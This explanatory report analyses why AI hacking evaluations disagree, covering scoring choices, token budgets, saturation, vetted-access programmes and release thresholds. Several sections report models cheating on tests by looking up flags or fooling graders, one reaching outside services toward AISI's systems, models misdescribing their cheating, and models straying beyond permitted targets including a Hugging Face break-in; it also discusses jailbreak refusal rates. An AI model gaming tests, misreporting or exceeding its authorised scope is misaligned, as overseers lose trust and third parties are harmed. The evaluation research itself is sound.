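Besides using different scaffolds, two testers may allow different numbers of attempts, stop the model at different points and choose different tasks. Each of these choices can change a model's score and the gap between two models. A choice that raised every model's score equally couldn't explain the main disagreement between OpenAI and XBOW. OpenAI saw no improvement from o3 to GPT-5, while XBOW saw a large one from its earlier engine to GPT-5.

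### Attempts

OpenAI scored GPT-5 over 12 attempts (pass@12), while XBOW compared its agents' vulnerability lists after a single run each. The extra attempts raised GPT-5's score, so they can't explain why OpenAI found so little ability.

Later tests by Britain's AISI show how much the number of attempts can matter. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks on average and GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives AISI's results over five attempts as 90.5% for GPT-5.5 and 71.4% for GPT-5.4. If both sets of figures cover the same tasks, the extra attempts raised each model's score by about 19 points and left the gap between them almost unchanged.

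Pass@12 hides gains in consistency, but it should rise when a model solves new tasks, and de Moor and Ziegler reported that GPT-5 also found more elusive vulnerabilities. GPT-5 scored 27%, presumably on the professional-level challenges, which left plenty of room for new successes, yet OpenAI saw no net gain there. OpenAI's way of counting attempts therefore explains at most part of the disagreement.

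### Token and time budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), turns, hours or dollars an attempt may use. If the limit ends attempts too early, the score will be too low. Running twelve short attempts doesn't make up for this when the task needs one long attempt.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and Irregular measured this effect on subsets of their private hacking tasks, using models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work so the model could keep going. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

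In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but testing becomes expensive because many tasks are repeated many times.

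AISI nevertheless uses a much lower cap, 2.5 million tokens, to track progress over time. It summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Under the cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) acknowledges that the cap and a simple scaffold understate what models can do. AISI keeps the cap because it makes models comparable and because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

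In July, AISI compared the two budgets directly. The horizons in the table come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, and the doubling times from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

| Measure | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
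| Time horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time for the frontier horizon to double | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The 14-hour figure is shaky, though the direction of the effect is much better supported. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

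A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew in proportion to human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. No model completed AISI's simulated corporate intrusion, about 20 hours' work for an expert, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

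Other studies also link larger budgets to higher scores in hacking, but not in every kind of task. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of exploitation skills, of 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with six hours. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replays finished attempts and marks those that spent more than $0.80 as failures. This isolates the effect of the budget because the model, task and attempt are identical, although an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently. Success on Cybench's CTF challenges rose with spending. On a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score while spending less than some of its rivals.

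A score can stop rising before the model reaches its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a cap on turns or a time-out can cause such plateaus.

It is uncertain how far this applies to GPT-5, because OpenAI did not state a token limit for its tests. Pattern Labs, now Irregular, limited GPT-5 to 50 turns per challenge, a twentieth of its limit in the later study. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a tight limit could have narrowed the gap between GPT-5 and o3. But AISI says that extra budget rarely made much difference before November 2025, three months after GPT-5's release. XBOW's benchmark also had a fairly tight limit of 80 actions, and GPT-5 still did far better on it than the earlier engine.

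The effect of budget is also hard to separate from that of scaffolding. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed published results for 18 models on benchmarks outside security and found that most specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens. A platform that runs several agents on one target may gain in the same way. XBOW did not publish how many tokens its agents used, so some of the apparent benefit of its design could come from using more tokens.

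### The mix of tasks

XBOW tests only web applications, which are one of five categories in OpenAI's CTF collection. A model could improve a lot at web hacking without raising its average score on such a mixed collection by much.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has 100 challenges, 20 of them about web applications.

| Type of challenge | Number | Solved by older model | Solved by newer model |
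|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Everything else | 80 | 32 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40 |

A company that tests only web applications would see the pass rate double from 40% to 80%. The developer would see 40% both times. In general, if web challenges make up a share w of the collection, then

change in overall score = w × (change on web) + (1 − w) × (change on the rest)

which here is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0 points.

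For the total to stay exactly level, the newer model has to get worse at something else. This is plausible, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If the newer model in the example had held steady on the other 80 challenges, its total would have risen to 48%. A developer would need a fairly precise test to notice that gain, and could not tell from the total that the web score had doubled.

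Web challenges can be a small minority of a CTF collection. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) used all 23 of Cybench's medium-difficulty challenges, of which 13 were cryptography and 4 were web. OpenAI did not publish the proportions in its own collection or GPT-5's score in each category. GPT-5's combined score could therefore understate its ability at web testing, or overstate it if web was its weakest category.

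*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) suggests that GPT-5 was good at more than web hacking. The model entered live competitions that also included reverse engineering and cryptography, and it outperformed 90–95% of competitors. In one of the year's hardest events it came 25th, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. However, a ranking against people isn't comparable with a percentage of challenges solved, and without a matching result for o3, the ranking doesn't show how much GPT-5 improved on that model.

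### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test can't distinguish two models if both solve every task or both fail every task. OpenAI's cyber range was too hard to distinguish GPT-5 from o3, because almost every attempt without hints failed.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows how suddenly scores on such a test can rise. The company's private challenges cover skills such as cryptanalysis, reverse engineering and exploit development, and the hard ones require a model to combine several vulnerabilities or work out an undocumented protocol. On the hard tasks, the average score of the best models available at each date was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

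The models may have improved more gradually than their scores. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, one that is 80% reliable at each step completes about 1% of attempts. At 90% it completes 12%, and at 97% it completes 54%. These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the steps are independent and that the model can't recover from a mistake.

Irregular also changed its scaffolds over the period, and it credits the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and tools. Its 60% therefore doesn't measure how much the models alone improved, but it does show that a near-zero score is a poor predictor of what models will do six months later.

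*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when the best models score near the highest achievable result and differ by no more than chance could produce. Several cybersecurity tests have come close to this point. According to Irregular, the best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Anthropic called Cybench saturated when it released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on CVE-Bench with one attempt per task. Even under AISI's tight token cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the narrow suite every time.

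In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025. He said that Armadin's agents, with extra training and human expertise, had surpassed all the benchmarks within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits if customers think that public benchmarks are no longer very informative.

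Slater's description doesn't fit the harder tests that researchers have published since. On *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which uses networks like those of companies, GPT-5.5 in the plain coding agent Codex scored 32% with three attempts per task and 46% with more specific hints. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a nearly perfect score on CVE-Bench, scored at most 35 on ExploitGym. In 2026, a model could therefore look almost perfect or fail most of the time, depending on which test its developer chose.

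GPT-5's scores in OpenAI's results were far below the maximum, so saturation doesn't explain them. Saturation is a bigger problem for comparisons among the models of 2026, because a model that solves every task could be slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires.

### Cheating and leaked answers

The causes described so far mostly make a developer's score too low or a gap between models too small, but cheating makes scores too high. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's CAISI, reported on a search of the centre's old test records for cheating. They count a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the measurement, even if no rule forbids it. Two forms are finding the answer, for example in an online walkthrough, and fooling the automatic grader.

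Models looked up answers in 0.3% of the Cybench records. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, models got credit without doing the intended task in 4.8% of the records, for instance by overwhelming a server with traffic instead of exploiting a particular vulnerability. Both rates are lower bounds. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common, and every model tried and failed to guess a Cybench flag at least once.

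In CAISI's Cybench records, only o3 and GPT-5 solved challenges by looking up the answer, o3 once and GPT-5 three times. OpenAI compared the same two models on public challenges, but its description of the test doesn't say whether they had internet access. If they did, lookups would probably have helped GPT-5 more and made its improvement over o3 look bigger, so cheating is unlikely to explain why OpenAI didn't find a bigger improvement.

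Kouremetis and colleagues, of the security company Dreadnode, found far more cheating when they gave 22 models web access and no instruction against looking up answers. Of 210 successes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, or 26.1% when counting only passes without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but showed signs of cheating on eight of them.

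Kouremetis and colleagues found a much higher rate of cheating than CAISI, partly because they counted differently. They flagged any search that named the challenge or the competition, even if they hadn't confirmed that the model found a solution, and they reported the result as a share of successes rather than of all records. The 15-point difference between the two averages also overstates how much cheating inflated the scores. When the researchers told the models not to cheat, clean successes rose to 34–36%, depending on the wording of the instruction. Many models had apparently looked up answers to challenges they could have solved, so cheating probably inflated the scores by closer to 5 to 7 points.

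The study ran each model only once per condition, so its figures for single models are rough. It also reviewed the developers' own reports and found that none of the four companies that publish cybersecurity evaluations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) described checking those results for cheating. AISI checks for cheating by reading the records of every evaluation it publishes, and as far as it knows, none has inflated its published results.

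The checks are necessary because, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

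A model may also remember an answer from its training data, in which case there is no search to detect. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared results on a public collection of old challenges with results in five live competitions, whose challenges were new. The same three models and two scaffolds had success rates of 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the new ones. Some of that difference could be because the live competitions were harder.

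To hold difficulty constant, Lee and colleagues reran two of the models on the old challenges with an instruction not to use prior knowledge of the task. The success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which suggests that memory had helped. But the instruction banned "any pre-trained knowledge", so it may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate expertise. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that existing methods for detecting memorised answers examine a benchmark as a whole and can't show whether a model earned a particular success. OpenAI had reduced the risk of memorisation in July 2025 by adding more recent challenges to its collection, but all of them were still public.

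### Which causes have the best evidence

The table lists the causes with the strongest evidence first. The last column covers what is known about the GPT-5 case, where the order would be different.

| Cause | Effect on a developer's score | General evidence | Role in the GPT-5 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight budget | Too low | Strong; AISI and Irregular tested the same models and tasks at several budgets | Possible, but OpenAI's limit is unknown and GPT-5 predates the largest effects |
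| Several attempts | Too high compared with a single run | Strong; it follows from the arithmetic | Can hide better consistency, but not new successes |
| Tests that are too hard or too easy | Too low, with gaps between models too small | Strong | Clear on the cyber range, not on the CTF challenges |
| Cheating and leaked answers | Too high | Strong that it happens, weak on how much it adds | Probably works against XBOW's explanation |
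| Mix of tasks | Either | Moderate; newer models improve unevenly | Plausible, but OpenAI published no scores by category |

Although the mix of tasks has the least direct evidence, it may be the most important cause of the disagreement over the CTF results, since none of the other causes readily explains why GPT-5 failed to beat o3 there. OpenAI could test this without running anything again by publishing both models' scores on the web challenges.

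## From test scores to what deployed systems can do

Even with a perfect measurement of GPT-5's hacking ability, XBOW's customers would not have known what its product would find for them, and OpenAI would not have known how much help a criminal could get from the public version. Best-case capability is the most a model can achieve with any scaffold, any budget and no safeguards. Delivered performance is what a product built on the model does for people with permission to use it. Misuse potential is what someone without permission can get out of the model despite its safeguards.

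For the same model and the same tasks, best-case capability is at least as high as what a product or a misuser achieves, because it allows for everything either might do. Either of the two may achieve more than the other. A security company with approved access may get more from a model than a criminal whose requests the model refuses. But the criminal can ignore the limits on damage and the list of forbidden systems that a client sets for the company.

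A developer's test usually produces one score, and readers may take it as an estimate of all three. The score is likely to understate best-case capability if the developer used a simple scaffold or a tight budget. It can also overstate delivered performance, because test conditions are often easier than a client's. Developers often test with refusals switched off, give credit for one success in many attempts, and use networks that nobody is defending. A client also needs things that finding a hidden flag doesn't test, such as a clear report and an agent that stays within the agreed limits.

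After some of its own models exploited Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI began to measure whether models stay within the target they have permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond that target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The tasks seem designed to provoke this behavior, so 48% is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary work. Still, a penetration test that strays into another company's systems is a serious failure, even if a benchmark that checks only whether the model found the flag would count it as a success.

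### How often models agree to do security work

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models because developers were trying to help them without also helping criminals. OpenAI responded in August 2026 by expanding Daybreak, its vetted-access programme.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters OpenAI normally runs around it. Daybreak Red gives access to models with extra security training, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI verifies users' identities, requires legal attestations and monitors users' activity.

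To show what the extra access provides, OpenAI measured how often each model responds to requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login system.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

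Removing the filters raised Sol's rate by only half a point, so nearly all the refusals on these requests came from the model's own training. OpenAI created the test to measure how much less often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, and presumably chose requests that Sol tends to refuse, so the 1.5% doesn't apply to security work in general. OpenAI recommends Sol with Daybreak Blue to most defenders for jobs such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

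Completing a request is also not the same as succeeding at it. OpenAI's rate counts responses, and a model can respond with an exploit that doesn't work. If a model completes a share r of the requests and a share q of those responses are correct, then

success rate = r × q

On direct requests of this kind, Sol can't succeed more than 1.5% of the time, however capable it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber's success rate could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

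OpenAI's capability tests show a much smaller difference between the two models than the completion rates do. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, finding new vulnerabilities in open-source software, and judging how serious they were. Sol did better on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, where the model must develop a weakness in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit within 300 turns. Raising the limit to 600 turns narrowed the gap. The Cyber model tends to use more tokens, so some of its advantage on other tests may come from working longer.

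Refusals matter more to a platform than to someone asking a single question, because an agent may send the model many sensitive requests in one test, and even an occasional refusal can end a long run. If a job required ten requests as sensitive as those in OpenAI's set, and the model's responses were independent of each other, GPT-5.6-Cyber would comply with all ten about 60% of the time and GPT-5.5-Cyber about 0.4%. In practice the responses aren't independent, since a model that has complied with the first step will often comply with the next, and most steps in a penetration test are less sensitive than these requests.

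The software around a model also changes how often the model refuses. In the test on a university network, GPT-5 refused to work in MAPTA but not in ARTEMIS. A platform's refusal rate could therefore be well above or below OpenAI's figures for the same model.

Access also depends on commercial agreements. According to Axios, companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build the Daybreak models into their security products. A competitor limited to the standard model could get worse results even with an equally good scaffold.

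### What a misuser could get

Someone misusing a model is unlikely to ask for help as openly as a professional would. They may instead use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol therefore failed to refuse 41% of the jailbreak requests, although it completed only 1.5% of the advanced requests in the Daybreak test. The gap suggests that a low completion rate on open requests offers little reassurance about people who disguise what they want, though it doesn't measure how much a jailbreak helps, because the two sets of prompts differ. Testers who are honest about their purpose might even get less help from the standard model than people who hide theirs.

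Persistence could also help someone trying to misuse a model. If each attempt against GPT-6 Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, at least one of eight attempts would avoid it about half the time. This calculation probably overstates the risk, because the model may refuse some requests every time. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors more of their activity, which should make repeated attempts harder. A response that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

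These figures cover only OpenAI's models under OpenAI's control. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computers faces no account checks or monitoring, though the model may be weaker. Developers have documented real intrusions by attackers who used language models in purpose-built software.

### The Zero Energy test

Britain's AISI has published the most realistic test so far of what a frontier model can do to a company network when the model's safeguards are off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in the earlier ranges, but in Zero Energy they had to discover one that the designers had not intended.

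The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
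|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in Constantin's headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

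A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve straight successes don't prove that a model never fails. Even so, the range can no longer separate the two Astra models by success rate, only by speed and cost. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

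AISI also noted that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. This is closer to how a skilled human tester works than recalling known techniques, which CTF challenges often reward.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given an alert team plenty of time to notice. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the model had fewer ways in but also less to search.

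A setup error made the task easier by giving the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. AISI says this effectively put them in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence of what the Astra models can do once inside a well-secured network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from the internet. The error presumably affected all three models, in which case it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

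Internet access was off throughout, so no model could look up help online. Thesis9 does not describe the scaffold, which could have affected the comparison between the models. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, and says they support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as Critical in cybersecurity. The results are a poor guide to what customers can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI tested a pre-release version and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for a smaller group of approved security users, whose activity it still monitors. That version's success rate on Zero Energy would depend on how often it refused along the way.

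### XBOW's place on the HackerOne leaderboard

Results from live systems avoid many of these problems because the networks are real and nobody has prepared them for the test. XBOW's best-known live result came in 2025, before GPT-5, when it reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Al-Sibai's *AI Seizes Top Spot on Leaderboard for White Hat Hackers* reported that this was the first time an AI had led such a ranking.

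The leaderboard rewards the number of accepted reports, so it strongly favours anyone who can test many targets at once. Suppose a person examines 10 systems and finds a valid vulnerability in half of them, while a platform examines 1,000 and finds one in 2% of them. The platform would rank far higher, with 20 findings to the person's 5, but a client with a single system to test would do much better to hire the person.

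A large volume of findings is useful in itself, especially at a low price. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, told Bloomberg that a test by people costs about $18,000 on average and can take weeks, which leads companies to put it off. Even if a platform finds less than an expert would, it could still improve security at a company that would otherwise not test at all. The ranking is reasonable evidence that XBOW could find real vulnerabilities at scale, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly the platform tests any one customer's systems.

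XBOW called its system fully autonomous, but people checked each finding because, as Al-Sibai explains, the platform sometimes makes things up. The leaderboard therefore shows the quality of XBOW's reports after people had removed errors, though this doesn't mean that people found the vulnerabilities. Without the reviewers, clients would have received more false reports, and XBOW would probably have had a lower reputation. A customer who wants to know what the product does unaided would need the acceptance rate before review.

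### A practitioner's objections

A professional web application tester argues in *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* that companies have inflated many of their claims about AI penetration testing. The tester couldn't get access to XBOW's or Terra's AI testing platform and instead tried Strix, a tool available on GitHub, with GPT-5.

A tester ran Strix against three deliberately vulnerable targets without giving it their source code. On a practice website, it found none of several easy vulnerabilities. On a page containing a single flaw, it found the flaw only after the tester pointed to the exact place, and then spent about a million tokens, or $1, confirming it. A conventional scanner also missed the flaw without that help, but with it confirmed the flaw in under a second. On a practice application with full documentation, Strix hardly got past the first page. In two and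 a half days and nearly 7 million tokens, it found one vulnerability.

The tester says that this "wasn't a scientific test", and it is weak evidence about GPT-5. In Codex, the same model solved an average of 67% of XBOW's public web challenges, so the failure probably had more to do with Strix or the way it was running. The tester suspected that usage limits might have slowed the model and gave up when the tool seemed stuck for 40 minutes. Strix also used only about a seventh, in total, of the 50 million tokens that AISI has allowed for a single attempt.

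The experience is more useful, though, as evidence of how well these systems work for buyers. A professional followed the instructions, paid for a frontier model and got almost nothing. Published scores come from people who know their scaffold well and can repair it when it breaks. Buyers who lack that knowledge may get much worse results from the same model.

The tester also makes several arguments that don't depend on the experiment, one of which is about scale. Automated tools can work on many targets at once, and the tester thinks this explains much of XBOW's success on HackerOne, where many competitors are less skilled or less well funded. Simpler automation, used intelligently, might have achieved similar results. Nobody has tested this, but it fits what the leaderboard rewards.

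XBOW claimed to have found more than 1,000 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that the software's makers don't yet know about. The tester also disputes this wording, because he or she believes that most were simple faults in individual applications, which security professionals wouldn't normally call zero-days. If so, XBOW's count could be accurate and still mislead readers about how serious the faults were or how difficult they were to find.

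The tester also suspects that companies obscure how much their staff contribute. Terra illustrated its product with a technical example in which its tool did not carry out the attack, and Terra did not claim that the tool could have. A company could also assign extra staff to a trial to win a contract, then provide fewer afterwards. The post offers no evidence that XBOW or Terra has done this, but a customer could guard against it by asking how many staff hours went into each result.

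The tester admits to a bias, since these products could make the tester's job less valuable or eliminate it if they succeed. XBOW has the opposite interest. The tester also predicted that the post would "age badly".

### What later models change

GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5 on both XBOW's private benchmark and its public challenges, so a buyer in late 2026 can start with a much stronger model than the one the tester used.

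Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses harder targets. Models have to meet specific security objectives on real software and hardware by finding vulnerabilities that nobody planted.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra at least doubled Sol's success rate at each difficulty level where either model succeeded. The difficulty labels look unreliable, since Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. This may be because there are few challenges at each level, or because the labels reflect what people, rather than models, find hard. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that benchmark gives the model a vulnerability to start from, so a model could score perfectly there and still often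 fail on FrontierCyber.

OpenAI has also run GPT-5.6-Cyber on widely used software and reports that it found two unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, over 400 in a popular operating system kernel, and three critical ones in a popular database. These are zero-days in the ordinary sense, and many are far more serious than the faults the tester complained about. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, an early customer, said that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models had failed to resolve in weeks of occasional effort. However, OpenAI chose that testimonial, and it did not say how many people or how much computing the searches required.

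The findings also come from research on large bodies of code, while the tester had tried a tool on websites from the outside. XBOW found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance fell more when it lost access to a running website than when it lost access to the site's code, which is a reason not to assume that success at one kind of work carries over to the other. People also remained involved, as OpenAI's researchers validated the Chrome vulnerabilities before reporting them to Google, which has since fixed the more serious flaw.

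## How release decisions allow for capability that tests miss

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before outsiders have had much chance to build software around it. For example, XBOW published its GPT-5 results eight days after the model's release, too late to influence OpenAI's decision. The developer therefore has to decide how much capability to assume beyond what its own tests found.

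### The cost of assuming too little or too much

Call the ability that a developer measures M, and the extra ability that better elicitation would bring out d. The model's best-case capability is then M + d. If T is the capability threshold, the model needs safeguards when

M + d ≥ T

A developer that waits until a model's measured capability reaches the threshold for action will act late whenever its tests understate that capability. It can instead add an allowance to the measurement and act when the total reaches the threshold. The developer may still act late if the allowance is smaller than the understatement, but if the allowance is larger, it may restrict a model that doesn't need restricting, which would hold back people who would have used the model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

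In the following invented example, a developer releases a model every three months. The threshold is 60 and the untested gain is always 15.

| Release | Measured ability (M) | Best-case capability (M + d) | Acts with no allowance? | Acts with an allowance of 15? | Acts with an allowance of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 55 | No | No | Yes |
| April | 48 | 63 | No | Yes | Yes |
| July | 56 | 71 | No | Yes | Yes |
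| October | 64 | 79 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The models need safeguards from April. If the developer makes no allowance for capability that its tests miss, it adds safeguards in October, after releasing two models without them. If it makes an allowance of 30, it restricts the January model unnecessarily.

Real developers don't know d. Suppose the developer in this example thinks d is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. The April model needs safeguards if d is at least 12, which has a probability of 8/20, or 40%. For the July model, the probability is 80%.

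Whether 40% is high enough depends on the costs. Let L be the cost of releasing a model without safeguards that it needs, R the cost of restricting a model unnecessarily, and p the probability that the model needs safeguards. The expected cost of doing nothing is pL and that of acting is (1 − p)R, so the developer should act when

p > R / (R + L)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should act when the probability reaches 50%, which means waiting until July. If a missing safeguard is nine times as harmful as the other mistake, the developer should act at 10% and restrict the April model.

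In practice, T is also uncertain. OpenAI describes its High level in words, and no test score corresponds exactly to automating operations "against reasonably hardened targets", so the company has to choose which scores to treat as warning signs. Setting those scores low has the same effect as adding an allowance, even if nobody states its size.

### How OpenAI came to rate models as High

In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 was below its High capability level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, the first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level.

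OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain GPT-5.4 had the abilities that define High. It applied the safeguards because the model had met all of its "canary thresholds", the warning scores for three tests, so it could not rule out High. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required advanced exploits, automation of a whole attack and consistent execution. It matched one of the three tests to each skill.

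The evidence that GPT-5.4 met the threshold for a High rating was mixed. It passed 11 of 15 cyber-range scenarios, but two of its four failures were in scenarios about getting past security controls, which a hardened target would have. OpenAI acted on test results that it did not consider sufficient for a High rating, and so accepted a fair chance of restricting a model still below the threshold.

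OpenAI's outside tester, Irregular, had also reduced the untested gain by raising its limit from 50 turns per challenge for GPT-5 to 1,000 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 solved all five of Irregular's hard challenges in that test. When better testing raises M, a developer can use a smaller allowance for the same level of safety.

OpenAI decided that GPT-5.6 had not reached Critical, the level above High, because in testing the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This decision has the same weakness as the GPT-5 verdict, since the model may have an ability that the testers failed to bring out.

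OpenAI was more cautious with the next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, after only a few days of internal results, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

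The early announcement matters because a dangerous model can do harm before release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, so the company has to judge a model whose abilities may still be growing. The Hugging Face break-in occurred during an evaluation, when no customer was using the models involved. If OpenAI allowed for capability that tests miss only on release day, it would be too late to prevent that kind of accident.

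### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI stopped using CTF challenges and CVE-Bench to assess High capability because models' scores had come too close to the maximum. It replaced them with harder tests of exploit development, vulnerability discovery and reverse engineering, and again asked Irregular to run its own tests.

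| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI): exploiting software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: reverse engineering, four attempts per task | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

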